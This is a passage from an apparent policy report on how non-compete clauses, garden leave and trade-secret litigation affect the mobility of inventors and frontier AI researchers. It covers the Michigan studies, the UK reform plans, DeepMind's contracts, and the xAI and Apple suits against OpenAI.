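The rate of leaving doubled relative to the comparison states, but the difference is only about 15 moves per 10,000 patents. Nearly half of that difference comes from the fall in the comparison states' rate, which Marx and colleagues traced mostly to California and Connecticut. The overall pattern held when they left those two states out.

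Several checks support the link to non-competes. Ohio, a neighbour that had similar economic troubles but did not change its law, had no comparable outflow, and neither did any other state with at least 1 percent of American patents. Transfers within a company, which a non-compete does not affect, did not rise in Michigan. Excluding moves to California, or industries that were shrinking in Michigan, made little difference to the result.

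The size of the effect is much less certain. The matched sample contains 23,351 patents, of which about 0.2 percent reveal a move, so the estimate depends on only about fifty moves. It also depends heavily on the adjustment for other factors. The Michigan rate rises by a third in the raw figures but sevenfold, from 0.04 to 0.31 percent, in the adjusted model. When Marx and colleagues pretended that the law had changed in 1984 or 1986, the effect shrank by about half and lost statistical significance. They took this as support for the 1985 date, but moving the date by one year in a 22-year window shouldn't matter so much, and the drop may be another sign of how few moves there were.

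The inventors who left tended to be the valuable ones. Among inventors with more citations per patent than the median, the relative risk of leaving after 1985 was 187 percent higher in Michigan than in the comparison states, compared with 46 percent higher among the rest. The gap was even wider for inventors with many past collaborators. Marx and colleagues suggest that such people have more to lose by waiting and hear about more jobs elsewhere. If the same holds for AI, a law that moved only a handful of people could still matter, because they might include the most sought-after researchers.

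The repeal seems to have mostly changed where inventors leaving Michigan went, with little effect on how many left, although Marx and colleagues call the result a "brain drain". Of 1,527 moves out of the state between 1975 and 2005, only 313 were to the ten non-enforcing states, while 250 were to Ohio and Indiana, which both enforced non-competes. After the repeal, the odds of moving to a non-enforcing state roughly doubled relative to the comparison states, while the odds of moving to an enforcing state fell by more than a quarter. If about a fifth of departing inventors were already choosing non-enforcing states, the two changes almost exactly cancel out. This calculation is rough because the one-fifth share comes from the whole period.

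This may explain why a newer study seems to contradict the Michigan result. *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) examines changes in non-compete law across the country from 1991 to 2016. In a later summary, Reinmuth and Rockall report that stricter enforcement reduces job changes within a state but doesn't meaningfully increase the number of inventors moving between states. That total can stay flat if some people change their destination and others stay put. The legal changes were also much smaller than Michigan's. The average change moved a state about 9 percent of the way from no enforcement to full enforcement, which gave people little reason to leave.

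Inventors can also avoid a non-compete by changing fields. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) cites Mueller (2022), who found that strict enforcement makes inventors more likely to switch industries. A machine-learning researcher could do this fairly easily by moving from a general AI laboratory to a bank or a drug company. The researcher would then leave the pool of frontier AI developers without crossing a border.

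### Inventing and investing

Defenders of non-competes expect stricter law to raise research spending, while Gilson's argument implies that it reduces invention. Two research teams have tested these predictions on dozens of legal changes, both using an index that scores each state on seven questions, such as what an employer must prove in court. A typical change is small and technical. In 2002, for example, a judge in a Virginia case held that an employer must offer more than continued employment in return for a non-compete signed after the job began, and the state's score on that point fell from 8 to 3 out of 10.

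About nine in ten of the legal changes in the Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei data came from court rulings of this sort. A ruling usually arises from a dispute between one employer and one worker, so it is less likely than a statute to reflect lobbying or the state of the local economy. Both teams compared states where the law changed with states where it did not, over the same years.

| After an average-sized increase in enforceability | Johnson and colleagues | Reinmuth and Rockall |
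|---|---|---|
| Legal changes used | First change in each of 15 states | 26 changes (2024 version) |
| Inventors changing employer | Down 3.5% | Down 31% after five years |
| Patents | Down 16 to 18% over ten years, weighted by citations | Down about 14% within five years |
| New businesses | Down 3.1% in innovative industries | Little change |

The two teams' estimates are close for patents but far apart for job changes. Part of the gap may come from using patents to track careers. If stricter law leads to fewer patents, researchers have fewer chances to observe a job change, so mobility appears to fall even if people move as often as before. Johnson and colleagues measured this bias by simulating job changes at a constant rate and checking how many would have shown up in patent records. The simulated changes also appeared to decline after the law became stricter. Without the correction,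 they would have estimated a fall in mobility of about 11 percent, roughly two-thirds of which was due to the bias.

The same bias could inflate other estimates based on patents, though probably not by enough to raise an estimate from 3.5 percent to 31 percent. It is also less of a concern in Michigan, where patenting kept pace with a weighted average of the comparison states until 1995. Johnson and colleagues repeated their test with census data on job changes in innovative industries, which don't depend on patents, and found almost the same small effect, though only three states in that test had a legal change. Even so, the smaller figure seems more reliable for the average inventor.

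Frontier AI researchers may be more sensitive to these laws than the average American inventor, because they work in a young field where new companies raise large sums from investors. Reinmuth and Rockall found that job changes fell by 64 percent among inventors at companies backed by venture capital. Patents fell by 32 percent in young technical fields, including many in software, and by 13 percent in older ones.

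Company accounts give some support to the case for protection. Johnson and colleagues found that an average increase in enforceability raised listed companies' research and development spending, relative to their assets, by 10.4 percent. Protection therefore does seem to encourage investment, but the same companies then produced 26.8 percent fewer patents, so the extra money did not lead to more inventions. The spending result is also disputed. Jeffers (2023), using other legal changes and a different measure of each company's exposure, found more investment in buildings and equipment but no effect on research.

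Companies may have kept inventing but stopped patenting, since a company whose staff can't leave has less need of patents. Johnson and colleagues present two findings against this explanation. Patents also fell for drugs and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything because rivals can copy a product by studying it, though this estimate was less certain. Listed companies were also hardly any more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports. Reinmuth and Rockall add that companies did not shift away from patents on manufacturing processes, which are easier to hide than products. This evidence is fairly convincing for industry as a whole, but weaker for AI laboratories, whose training methods are mostly processes that a company can keep secret. Kang and Lee (2022) also found that companies in California did substitute between patents and secrecy when non-competes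 there became harder to enforce.

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether stricter law reduced invention nationally or only moved inventors and their inventions to other states. They found that fields of technology concentrated in states that became stricter produced fewer patents nationally than other fields. If inventions had only moved, these fields would have produced as many patents as any other. The estimates imply that if every state tightened its law by an average amount, patents in a typical field would fall by 23 percent, slightly more than the 18.4 percent fall when one state acts alone. This conclusion remains in the abstract of the January 2026 revision.

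Both teams think the most likely cause is that less knowledge moves between companies. Reinmuth and Rockall found that after non-competes became stronger, companies cited their own earlier patents more and other companies' patents less. This kind of fragmentation separates employers rather than places, so two laboratories on the same street in Boston could become as cut off from each other as laboratories in different countries.

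Johnson and colleagues left California and Washington out of their main estimates because patenting there grew so fast during the internet boom that no other state made a fair comparison. This gap matters particularly for AI because Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in those two states. Adding the two states back, along with Vermont, if anything made the estimated effect larger, but the main results describe states unlike them.

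### Trade-secret rulings and employers who sue

Non-competes are only one of the legal tools American states give employers. Over the same decades, courts in various states accepted or rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, and most legislatures adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that standardised and generally strengthened trade-secret protection. If states tended to tighten all these rules at once, studies of non-competes might be measuring the effect of trade-secret law instead.

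Johnson and colleagues tested whether changes in trade-secret law explained their result by adding to their model an existing record of court rulings on inevitable disclosure and an index of how strongly each state protected trade secrets. The estimated effect of non-competes on patents stayed essentially the same, which indicates that non-compete law has an effect of its own. Trade-secret law may still do harm, since a factor can have an effect without changing the estimate for another. In principle, a ruling for inevitable disclosure should discourage job changes among the same specialists who were affected by Michigan's repeal of its non-compete ban.

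An employer's reputation for suing may matter as much as the law. In "More stars stay, but the bright ones still leave", Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal (2014) studied American semiconductor companies that enforced their patents aggressively. According to Marx and colleagues' summary, the more highly skilled workers were more likely to leave such companies. This resembles the Michigan pattern, in which the most cited inventors were also the most likely to go. Threats over trade secrets could deter more people than threats over patents, however, because patents are public and a departing engineer can look up what they cover, while the limits of a trade secret are harder to know.

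Workers also respond to threats that never reach a court. In field research on people who left their industry when they left their jobs, Marx (2011) found only one who had done so because of a legal threat, which never became a lawsuit. The others had acted on their own. A count of lawsuits would therefore miss most of these laws' effects, and two countries with equally few suits could differ a lot in how free their researchers feel to leave.

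### From states to countries

None of these studies measures an effect across a national border. The closest to a national test comes from Austria, which in 2006 banned non-competes for workers below a pay threshold. Young (2024), cited by the CMA, found that job changes rose afterwards and that a disproportionate share of the moves were to better employers. This is evidence that the American findings on job changes are not unique to the United States. But the study covers lower-paid workers moving within Austria, so it does not show whether highly paid frontier AI developers would move between countries.

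Data on AI careers don't fill the gap yet. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They kept only moves between companies with headquarters in the same market, meaning the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia. A move from Google's London office to Meta in California would count as American, while one from a French start-up to Google's Paris office would be excluded. This restriction is reasonable for studying how companies compete, but it hides most of what matters for studying borders.

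The Michigan result is likely too high an estimate for moves between countries, because crossing a border is harder than moving between American states. Marx and colleagues chose to study states partly because visas and differences of language and culture matter much less there, which makes the effect of the law easier to isolate. If tightening the law added only about 15 moves per 10,000 patents when moving was easy, it should add fewer across a border, unless the two countries' laws differ more than Michigan's law changed in 1985. They could hardly differ much more, since Michigan went from a complete ban on non-competes to ordinary enforcement.

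Michigan inventors could also move to any of ten states that would not enforce their non-competes. Few places in the world both void non-competes and have a frontier laboratory, and California is the obvious example. The American evidence therefore suggests that strict law elsewhere would lead a few more people to move to California. This would concentrate the international pool of researchers, and nothing in these studies suggests that private law splits it.

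The samples would also miss many AI researchers. An inventor must hold at least two patents to appear in these data as having changed jobs, and the main estimate by Johnson and colleagues required five. Many AI researchers are early in their careers and publish their work or keep it secret instead of patenting it. Patents also date a move only roughly, usually to the midpoint between two filings. That is accurate enough for a study covering two decades, but not for a field that changes a lot in a year.

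The effect of high pay is harder to judge, because it could make people either more or less likely to move to escape a non-compete. Some well-paid people wait out the restriction. When Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google in 2006, the two sides agreed that Gundotra would not start for a year and would spend the time on philanthropy. The CMA thinks non-competes may restrict high earners less, since they can negotiate and have savings to live on. But high earners also lose more by waiting, and the Michigan inventors with the most valuable skills were the most likely to leave. This second effect seems likely to be stronger in AI, because developers' knowledge goes out of date while they wait, however much they have saved. It would apply to only a few hundred or a few thousand people, so a study of all inventors is unlikely to detect it.

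Large employers can make it easier to move, as the New York engineer's new employer did by changing the location of the job. An AI company with laboratories in several countries could offer a researcher whose non-compete is enforceable in one of them a job in another, and handle the visa and the move. The researcher would then move abroad because of employment law, even though the new employer might have an office a few streets from the researcher's old workplace.

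## Waiting periods for AI staff in Britain and California

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has researchers in both London and California. Google can try to make a departing researcher in London wait months before joining a rival, but it can't do this in California, even if the researcher there does the same work on the same model.

In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing four anonymous former DeepMind employees, that non-competes in the company's British contracts lasted up to twelve months. They said six months was usual for people working on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, while some senior researchers had the full twelve. Google paid some of them while they waited. The company replied that its contracts followed normal market practice. Windows Central quotes it as saying "we use noncompetes selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

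On 26 March 2025, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice-president at Microsoft's AI division, wrote in a public post to DeepMind staff that "every week one of you reaches out to me in despair" about how to escape notice periods and non-competes. De Freitas urged them not to sign such contracts, but was not a neutral source, because Microsoft competes with Google for these staff.

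Accounts from four former employees and an executive at a competitor are enough to confirm that the clauses exist, and Google did not deny it. These accounts don't establish how many of DeepMind's staff have signed one, how often Google releases people from the clauses early, or whether it has ever taken a researcher to court.

### Taking a Californian job under an English contract

Suppose a DeepMind researcher in London with a twelve-month non-compete accepts a job at a rival in San Francisco. English law almost certainly governs the contract, because the contract will usually name it, and if no law is named, British rules generally apply the law of the country where the employee habitually works. An employer can generally sue an employee living in the United Kingdom only in the part of the country where the employee lives. DeepMind would therefore go to the High Court in London, preferably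 before the researcher leaves, because a defendant who has settled abroad has more room to dispute the court's jurisdiction.

The judge starts by presuming that a non-compete clause is unenforceable. As the Department for Business and Trade explains in its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* (2025), the employer must show that the clause is reasonable, and courts are likely to accept more than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances. A full trial could easily take longer than the restriction lasts, so the main dispute is usually over an interim injunction, a temporary order that holds until trial. An employer seeking one needs to act quickly. In *Planon v Gilligan* (2022), the Court of Appeal refused an injunction largely because the employee had by then been working for the competitor for months.

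Meanwhile the researcher or the new employer can sue in California, where the clause is void. Section 16600.5 makes such clauses unenforceable wherever the parties signed them and, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes, forbids a former employer from trying to enforce one. A worker can sue for damages and an injunction, and can recover legal fees after winning. *Employers Beware* (Berman, Vail and colleagues, 2025) describes a rise in suits by employees against former employers over invalid or exaggerated non-competes, including one by a worker who says the company missed California's deadline of 14 February 2024 for telling staff that their clauses were void.

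The Californian statute does not bind an English judge, though, and California's own courts have been wary of blocking lawsuits elsewhere. In *Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic* (2002), the state's Supreme Court overturned an order that had stopped Medtronic from pursuing a case in Minnesota over a former employee's non-compete. Courts in London and San Francisco could therefore hear the same dispute at once and reach opposite decisions.

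A recent American case suggests that moving to California does not reliably free an employee from a non-compete. Michael Hermalyn left the betting company DraftKings in early 2024 for a Californian arm of its rival Fanatics. A federal court in Massachusetts applied that state's law and barred Hermalyn from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. Hermalyn argued that California's law should govern, but the appeals court in Boston upheld the order that September. An English judge would have even less reason to defer to California than a judge in another American state.

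However, an English order would be harder to enforce. An injunction is an order to a person, so the High Court can forbid the researcher to work for the rival in San Francisco, but Californian officials don't have to act on it. California's statute on recognising foreign judgments covers awards of money but not injunctions. A Californian judge would probably refuse to enforce an injunction that conflicts directly with state policy, and could refuse to enforce an award of damages on the same ground.

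The order still has force in England. Disobeying it is contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, and the court can also impose a fine or seize property. A researcher who owns a flat in London or hopes to move back has good reason to obey. The new employer may also hesitate, because English law lets a company sue a rival that knowingly induces someone to break a contract, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have London offices.

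Google also faces a risk, because its headquarters are in California and a court there could hear a claim that it had tried to enforce a void clause. It is hard to say which side faces the greater risk, since no court seems to have decided a case about an AI researcher in this position. The uncertainty probably favours the employer. In the earlier invented example, moving abroad to escape a twelve-month clause was worthwhile only if the chance of enforcement was below one in three, and few lawyers could promise that to someone who intends to keep ties with England.

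A researcher could avoid the conflict by transferring to Google's Californian offices, working there under a Californian contract, and resigning later. The visa might then be the obstacle, because the usual American visa for transfers within a company does not let its holder work for anyone else. If the plan succeeded, career data would show a transfer within Google and then an ordinary Californian job change. The Michigan studies treated non-competes as having no effect on transfers within a company, but that assumption may not hold for a company with offices in both jurisdictions.

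### The British plans for reform

The department published its working paper on 26 November 2025 and took responses until 18 February 2026. It estimated that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete clause, typically lasting about six months. In earlier polling, 71 percent of clauses were longer than three months. The department also worried that people obey clauses no court would enforce, partly because they would generally have to pay the other side's costs if they lost a lawsuit.

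The options would affect AI staff very differently. The table applies them to two invented people, a senior researcher with a twelve-month clause at a large laboratory and an engineer with a six-month clause at a forty-person start-up. Both earn more than any likely salary threshold.

| Option | Researcher at the large laboratory | Engineer at the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month limit for everyone | 3 months | 3 months |
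| Three-month limit above 250 employees, six months below | 3 months | 6 months |
| Outright ban | None | None |
| Ban below a salary threshold | 12 months | 6 months |
| Ban below a threshold, three-month limit above it | 3 months | 3 months |

A limit that depends on company size would suit AI start-ups best, since they could hire from Google after three months and still stop their own staff from joining rivals for six. A ban below a salary threshold would not help most frontier AI developers. One threshold the department mentions is £125,140 a year, where the highest rate of income tax begins. The department accepts that such a ban would not cover highly skilled workers, and suggests that adding a three-month limit would help in "tech and AI where we hear that non-compete clauses create frictions".

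The CMA backed this combination in February 2026. It had found that over 40 percent of workers in information and communications technology believe they have a non-compete, compared with about 26 percent of all workers. It relied on American history to support the benefits to innovation, citing Gilson's account of Silicon Valley. It also recommended narrower ways for employers to protect themselves, such as confidentiality agreements and paid notice periods with garden leave.

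AI founders have asked ministers to curb long notice periods and garden leave, as well as ban lengthy restrictions after employment. They made the request in an open letter, "Free to Start and Scale", which Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, issued on 29 September 2026. According to Koopman, 22 founders and executives signed it, including the heads of the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the video-generation company Synthesia. The signatories warned that if ministers dealt only with non-competes, companies could find other ways to stop staff leaving.

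Ten days later, on 9 October, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law in a speech in Manchester, *PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit* (2026). According to the official transcript, quoted by Ingham, he said the government would legislate so that non-competes stop being "a barrier to hiring for our most promising startups and scaling firms". Taken literally, that could mean a law that frees a DeepMind researcher to join a start-up but not to join OpenAI. Burnham gave no details or timetable. The same day, Crane (2026), of the barristers' chambers 11KBW, wrote in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the government intends to do something, but "it is not yet clear what that will be".

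The government does not appear to have published a bill by early December 2026, so a researcher who resigns in London is still subject to the existing case law. The announcement may not lead to a statute, since the previous government said in May 2023 that it would cap non-competes at three months and then took no action.

It is also unclear whether a law would cover notice periods. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, reported that the law would crack down on long notice periods. But Ingham quotes Burnham as promising only to "bring forward options to address the wider use of restrictive practices". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said the government would look at other restrictions such as long notice periods, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Neither politician appears to have promised a limit on garden leave.

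### Objections from finance, and longer garden leave

Banks, hedge funds and consulting firms oppose an outright ban, though several of their lobby groups accept some reform. Miles Celic of TheCityUK said the changes must not weaken an industry in which Britain leads the world. Mark Callaghan of the law firm Littler told Ward-Brennan that City employers see the clauses as essential to stop key people from quickly taking relationships, knowledge and business strategy to a rival. David Palmer of Addleshaw Goddard added that a long line of court decisions already protects workers from unreasonable clauses.

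The point about relationships matters little for AI laboratories, because their researchers seldom have clients to take with them. The point about knowledge applies to laboratories at least as well as to hedge funds. A rival could use a trader's strategy or a laboratory's training method within weeks, and theft of either is hard to prove if the person carries it only in memory. Palmer's reply is weaker, because case law protects only people who are willing to risk a lawsuit. In a 2022 government survey that the CMA cites, 90 percent of employees who knew about their clause before signing had not tried to negotiate it.

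Clients of the law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that a ban could hurt small and early-stage companies most. The AI founders say the opposite, and both could be right. A ban would let a start-up hire from Google at once, but it would also let Google hire the start-up's best engineer just as fast. The founders who signed the letter evidently think they would gain more than they would lose, which makes sense while most experienced people work for large companies.

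Employers also have other ways to make people wait. The law firm Freshfields lists longer notice periods, more garden leave, stricter enforcement of confidentiality terms, and share awards and bonuses that depend on compliance. It adds that the proposals leave unclear whether a ban would cover restrictions in a share plan. That could matter a great deal in AI, where shares are often a large part of senior pay. In a 2021 survey for the government, 62 percent of businesses with non-competes already used garden leave, other restrictions on leavers, or both.

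A cap on non-competes might change little, because employers could lengthen notice periods instead. Suppose a contract has three months' notice followed by a six-month non-compete, so that a researcher who resigns waits nine months. A three-month cap would cut the wait to six months. If the employer then doubled the notice period and sent people home on full pay, known as garden leave, the wait would be nine months again. For someone who earns £300,000 a year, the extra three months would cost the employer £75,000, far less than the cost of a large training run. English courts won't enforce garden leave for longer than the employer's interests justify, but they have accepted periods of several months.

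Whether this would defeat the reform depends on what harm the non-compete does. The department sees garden leave as a possible improvement because the worker gets paid, which is right if the main problem is lost income. But garden leave doesn't help a start-up that needs an engineer this month or a researcher whose knowledge is going out of date, and those are the complaints heard in the AI industry.

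Garden leave might also make it harder to escape a waiting period by moving to California. Someone on garden leave is still an employee, and in *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020) a California appeals court held that section 16600 does not stop an employer from forbidding staff to compete while it employs them. The people in that case were still working, and a judge might treat six months at home as a non-compete. But if the court's reasoning also applies to garden leave, a British ban on non-competes that pushed employers towards garden leave could leave a London researcher with a weaker defence in San Francisco than the present law does.

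### Testimony and measurement

Nobody seems to have shown that British AI researchers or start-ups moved to California because of these clauses. The British documents barely cover the matter. Of the fifteen questions at the end of the working paper, one is about inward investment and none is about people or companies leaving the country. The CMA's response has no figure for emigration either. Ministers say they have heard that the clauses cause friction in AI, and the founders say so from experience. Such testimony can reveal a problem that nobody has counted, but it comes from the people with the strongest feelings about the clauses or the most to gain from a change.

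The founders' letter also can't settle whether the restrictions drive people to emigrate, because many of its signatories built their companies in Britain despite them. A founder who left London for San Francisco to escape a non-compete would have little reason to sign a letter to British ministers. The signatories complain that Californian rivals can hire faster, which could be true even if nobody has emigrated.

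Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the data company Zeki, 25 percent of those who left DeepMind over the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These three companies, which together took 60 percent of the leavers, have headquarters in California. But they also have offices in London, and DeepMind's own Californian staff can join them without waiting, so the percentages don't show how many London leavers, if any, moved to the United States. They do suggest that non-competes have not kept DeepMind's people away from its closest rivals, though the clauses may have delayed some of them.

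Zeki's researchers offered another reason for the departures. DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, including by imposing a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and this may have made it less attractive to people who care about research. A researcher who left London for California in those months may have wanted more freedom to publish, but a higher salary could explain the move just as easily.

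To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know where each person worked before and after leaving, and what their contract said. Comparing staff on twelve-month clauses with staff on six-month ones would exaggerate the effect of the law, because the longer clauses go to senior people, who also get more offers from abroad. It would also miss anyone who turned down a London job because a Californian one had no waiting period.

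A British cap would allow a better test. If non-competes push people abroad, the share of departing London staff who take jobs in California should fall once the cap applies, relative to the share at Google's laboratories in Zurich or Paris, where the law would not have changed. But if employers replaced the lost months with garden leave, the London share might not fall even if waiting periods do drive people away. The test would therefore have to measure the whole wait, from resignation to the first day of the next job.

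## Lawsuits over copied or leaked code, and their reach across borders

An AI lab in California can't make a departing researcher wait before joining a rival, but it can sue over any trade secrets the researcher takes. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to such suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for their technology. A company can sue the former employee, the new employer, or both. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought both kinds of suit, with very different results.

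### xAI's case against its engineer

Xuechen Li was a senior engineer at xAI who worked on the later stages of training its Grok 4 model. OpenAI offered Li a job in July 2025, and Li accepted within days. xAI sued Li that August, alleging that Li had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account before leaving. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case was still running in June 2026, according to Konduparty in the news site American Bazaar.

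Within days of the suit, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California restricted Li's work. The court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over devices and accounts for examination. It also barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI "or any other competitor of xAI" until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information was gone. Li could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers. The order was due to expire after five weeks unless the court extended it.

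California's ban on non-competes did not prevent this order, because the judge acted on evidence about files, not on what Li knew. Li could still have taken a job at OpenAI outside generative AI, though OpenAI has few such jobs for a specialist in training models. The order also named no territory, so on its face it covered jobs at competitors in London as well as San Francisco.

OpenAI withdrew Li's offer. In the earlier model of a researcher's choice, the loss from a lawsuit was $1 million, but someone in Li's position also loses the new job, worth $600,000 in that example. With a 2 percent chance of being sued, this raises the expected loss only from $20,000 to $32,000. A researcher who has copied a code repository might face a 30 percent chance, which makes the expected loss $480,000 and cancels most of the gain from moving. Civil suits can therefore deter copying a good deal while barely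 affecting people who take nothing when they leave.

Li's position was worse than these figures suggest because Li was also under criminal investigation. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer at Beck Reed Riden who covered the case in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* and related posts, writes that the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI filed its complaint. Anything Li said in the civil case could help prosecutors. Judge Lin ruled that Li had to appear for questioning but could decline individual questions under the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself.

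### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI over the departure of eight engineers and executives in quick succession. It accused OpenAI of hiring them to obtain xAI's secrets, including source code and plans for data centres. OpenAI (2025) replied that it had lawfully sought out talent and had not improperly encouraged anyone to leave.

xAI had to connect OpenAI itself to the taking, and there were three ways to do it. It could show that OpenAI had acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, knowing or having reason to know that they were improperly obtained. It could show that OpenAI had induced the employees to take them. Or it could show that the employees had used the secrets after joining OpenAI, as part of their work there and at least partly for its benefit.

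On 24 February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint but let xAI amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). Two of the employees had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted messaging app at around the time they copied code, but she did not think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them.

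The claims about the other six were weaker. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), two had kept work chats on personal devices, one had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and xAI did not accuse two others of taking anything. Judge Lin had set out her tentative views before the ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). She wrote that holding a company automatically liable for a recruit's earlier copying was "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

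xAI argued that it could not find evidence of what OpenAI had done until the court let it demand documents. It asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence in other litigation. Judge Lin refused, on the ground that xAI should have investigated before it sued, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's second attempt focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said the slides covered its training recipes, which of them had worked best, and problems it had met in training. The first slide carried the words "confidential material". xAI argued that OpenAI had in effect asked Li to reveal secrets, and that the engineers listening must have recognised them.

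Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument on 15 June 2026 in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She wrote that asking candidates about past projects is "a routine part of the hiring process" and that an employer does not encourage theft just by asking. xAI had not alleged that Li displayed the slides. If Li did, the interviewers could have taken "confidential" to refer to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private, or thought the material was sensitive but not a trade secret. It was also unclear how much detail the slides contained, because xAI had not filed them with the court.

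Her second ground, which may matter more to other laboratories, was that courts interpret "acquisition" under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act to require active conduct. Listening would therefore not have been enough even if OpenAI had known that it was hearing secrets. On this reading, a laboratory that hears about a rival's failed experiments in an interview has not misappropriated them unless it sought them out or later uses or discloses them. She concluded that further amendment would be futile, which ended the case in her court.

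xAI's early success against Li had also hurt its case against OpenAI. Tishler points out that because the restraining order kept Li from starting work, xAI could not argue that Li had used its code at OpenAI. An employer that acts quickly protects its secrets, but may lose its claim against the company that benefits most from deterrence.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove use of its trade secrets, which Tishler thinks may be harder in AI than elsewhere. When a salesperson takes a customer list, the customers soon get calls, but a stolen training method leaves no such evidence, and a better model could equally come from the rival's own research. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars, WeRide got round this problem by pointing to the timing. The new company demonstrated advanced driving just ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and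 an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. That argument is weaker among frontier AI developers because they all release better models every few months.

Courts in California do sometimes rule against new employers. In April 2026 a federal judge in the state barred a company that supplies data to AI developers from using or disclosing information it allegedly got by interviewing and then hiring a rival's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). Judge Lin contrasted xAI's claims with an older case in which a company had received a technical report plainly marked with a rival's name and "Internal Only".

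### Apple and OpenAI

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The dispute is about consumer devices, not AI models, and like xAI's suits, it is between Californian companies. Apple does not accuse anyone of taking secrets to another country.

Apple's allegations come closer than xAI's to supplying what Judge Lin found missing. Shultz (2026) reports in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* that Apple alleges Tan asked candidates who still worked at Apple to bring hardware components to their interviews. If true, that would be inducement by a senior executive of the new employer. Apple also accuses Liu of keeping a work laptop and downloading dozens of confidential files after leaving for OpenAI, so the alleged taking happened during the new job.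 OpenAI and both employees deny the allegations.

OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November 2026. It said Apple encourages staff to do their work on personal devices and accounts, then keeps access to those accounts after they leave and uses what it finds to accuse them. OpenAI called this a "trap", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI also accused Apple of benefiting from documents taken by an employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. Apple denied using that employee to obtain OpenAI's secrets and called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case.

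OpenAI, a party to the case, said that 400 people had left Apple to work for it so far, despite Apple's reputation for secrecy. Because the figure is a running total, it doesn't show whether departures slowed after Apple sued. OpenAI says Apple sued partly to intimidate its remaining employees, so the rate of departures over the next year is worth watching, though a cooler job market or the launch of OpenAI's device could also change it.

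### How other countries' courts treat the new employer

xAI lost partly because it needed evidence that only OpenAI had. Other legal systems handle that problem differently, so the risk to a company that hires from a rival depends on where it can be sued.

| | American federal courts | England | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting evidence before a full lawsuit | Seldom: the owner first needs a plausible complaint | Search orders and early disclosure, if the owner already has strong evidence | Courts can order evidence preserved, but there is no American-style exchange of documents |
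| Who must prove that the secret was taken | The owner | The owner | The accused may have to disprove it once the owner offers preliminary evidence |
| Damages beyond the owner's loss | Up to twice the loss on top, if wilful and malicious | Normally none, but the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs | Up to five times the loss, if malicious and serious |

A Chinese case about electric cars suggests that these differences can decide the outcome. Nearly forty managers and engineers left the carmaker Geely for its rival WM Motor and related companies. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered WM Motor to pay about 640 million yuan, including punitive damages, though WM Motor was already in bankruptcy proceedings and Geely may never collect most of the money. The court treated the hiring as an organised attempt to obtain Geely's technology, and gave weight to how quickly WM Motor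 had brought out a car. Geely had more evidence than xAI, including patents WM Motor had filed that named former Geely staff as inventors. Still, a Chinese laboratory that hired eight people from one competitor in a summer would face more legal risk than OpenAI did.

Courts have also tried to control a person's work in another country. Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung in South Korea. TSMC sued in Taiwan, where the courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, even though Liang's two-year non-compete had already expired. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015. A Taiwanese court can't stop Samsung from employing anyone in Korea, so the order depended on Liang's own ties to Taiwan. The suit delayed Liang's work for Samsung but did not keep Liang in Taiwan or out of the industry.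 Liang never returned to TSMC, and in 2017 became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

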